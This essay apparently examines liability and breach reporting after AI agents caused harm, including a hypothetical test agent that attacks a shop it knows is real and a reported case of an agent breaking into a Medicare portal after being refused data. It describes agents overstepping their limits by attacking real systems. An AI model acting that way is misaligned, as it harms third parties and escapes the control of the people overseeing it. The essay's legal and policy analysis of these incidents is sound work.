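Suppose something similar happens with more parties. A bank wants to use an agent built on a developer's model, and hires a contractor to test it. One of the bank's employees writes the task and invents a company for the agent to attack. A real shop has the same name. The agent finds the shop online, notes in its reasoning that the shop is real and attacks it anyway, which costs the shop £100,000. A court might find that all four parties were negligent and divide the loss like this:

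| Party | What it did wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Test contractor | Left the network open | £45,000 |
| Model developer | Supplied a model that keeps attacking after it has recognised a real target | £25,000 |
| Bank | Let the test run with nobody watching | £20,000 |
| Employee who wrote the task | Didn't check the name and set no limits | £10,000 |

The shares are invented, and a court could choose others. An employer is normally liable for an employee's carelessness at work, so the bank's share, including its employee's, is £30,000. In England, the shop could demand the full £100,000 from any one party that is liable for the whole loss, and that party could then seek contributions from the others. If the bank pays, it can recover £25,000 from the developer. But if the contractor's agreement with the bank caps the contractor's liability at £10,000, the bank is left paying £65,000, more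 than twice its own share.

Australian states generally divide purely financial losses like this in proportion to fault, so each party owes only its own share. Under that rule, the shop loses £45,000 if the contractor goes bankrupt.

Small changes in the facts would change how much blame each party deserves. The developer should bear more if its own tests had shown that the model usually carries on after recognising a real target, and the developer had told nobody. If the developer had warned the bank in writing, the bank should bear more. If the employee had wanted the agent to attack the real shop, the agent would not be rogue, because the employee would have directed it. The ordinary law on hacking would then fit his case well.

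### Telling the victims

None of this helps a victim who doesn't know about the break-in. Eighty-three days passed between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's email. OpenAI apparently didn't notice the break-in for about 54 days, then knew about it for the other 29 without telling the agency. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it is better to notify with partial information.

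The email was incomplete anyway. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but in its public apology less than three weeks later, it said the model had accessed them. In the meantime, officials had repeated the first version in a briefing for the minister that described the incident as low impact. Early notice is useful, but the company has to correct it quickly, because a victim who believes no credentials were exposed may not change them.

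OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff noticed it almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of it on the 19th. The agency also had its own reasons for keeping quiet, and its security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed.

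Existing duties to report data breaches mostly don't cover such cases. Europe's data protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of the personal data it controls, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Medicare agent seems to have taken no personal data. The duty would also fall on the victim, which may not know what happened, while the agent's operator has the logs. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that notifying was currently at their discretion and that they would welcome a legal duty, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI has also acknowledged that there is no established standard for what a developer should disclose, CTech reports.

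Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said at the October hearing that the company would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". After discovering the false murder tip, Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police, which is barely within "a matter of days".

By late September OpenAI had notified "dozens of third parties" about its models' behaviour, and by the time of the hearing it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. That count includes only what OpenAI's review has found so far and doesn't measure how serious each case was. Much larger figures also circulate, but they describe the records OpenAI is searching, not the number of victims. The review covers billions of agent runs and around 50 petabytes of data, and costs the company more than $500,000 a day.

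The Australian review recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and agentic cyber incidents, and suggests protecting companies that report promptly, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). A company that fears prosecution may avoid searching its old logs carefully, and OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only by searching its logs. But if a prompt report brought full immunity, a company could be careless and then escape liability by reporting. Barring the use of the report as evidence, while leaving the company liable for what investigators prove by other means, would better preserve the incentives to report incidents and to prevent them.

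### Whether "rogue" shifts the blame

The Australian government said in a press release that "a rogue AI agent" had "infiltrated" its websites. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". Both statements present the AI as the one that acted and mention the company only afterwards, if at all.

Critics think such language excuses OpenAI. Dana McKay of RMIT University in Melbourne called the word "misaligned" a bit disingenuous, "because the models are programmed to overcome obstacles". Melanie Mitchell's complaint about "rogue" is similar. On this view, people at OpenAI decided to build a persistent model, remove the usual safeguards, connect it to the internet and give it a question it could not easily answer. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", as someone might after firing a gun.

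In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a claim against Air Canada, whose website chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

The reply is that the word is accurate, because the agent did not need to break in to answer the question about skin medicines. It could have reported that the figure was not public, as a human researcher would normally have done. An engineer who treats the incident purely as a failure of oversight will fix the network and the monitoring but leave in place a model that responds to a refusal by looking for a vulnerability in the server.

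McKay's point is strongest against the idea that OpenAI isn't responsible for the fault in the model, because OpenAI trained it. If a car's brakes fail, the manufacturer can hardly defend itself by saying that the brakes went rogue, and under a product liability law the driver has to prove that the brakes failed. Calling a model rogue can therefore help its developer in a criminal court, where it suggests that nobody intended the break-in, but hurt the developer in a civil court, where it comes close to admitting a defect.

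Calling an agent "rogue" may fairly shift some of the blame away from a company that only rents the model, because that company did not train the agent and could not have inspected it. How much blame shifts depends on what the developer had told the company and how much access the company then chose to give the agent.
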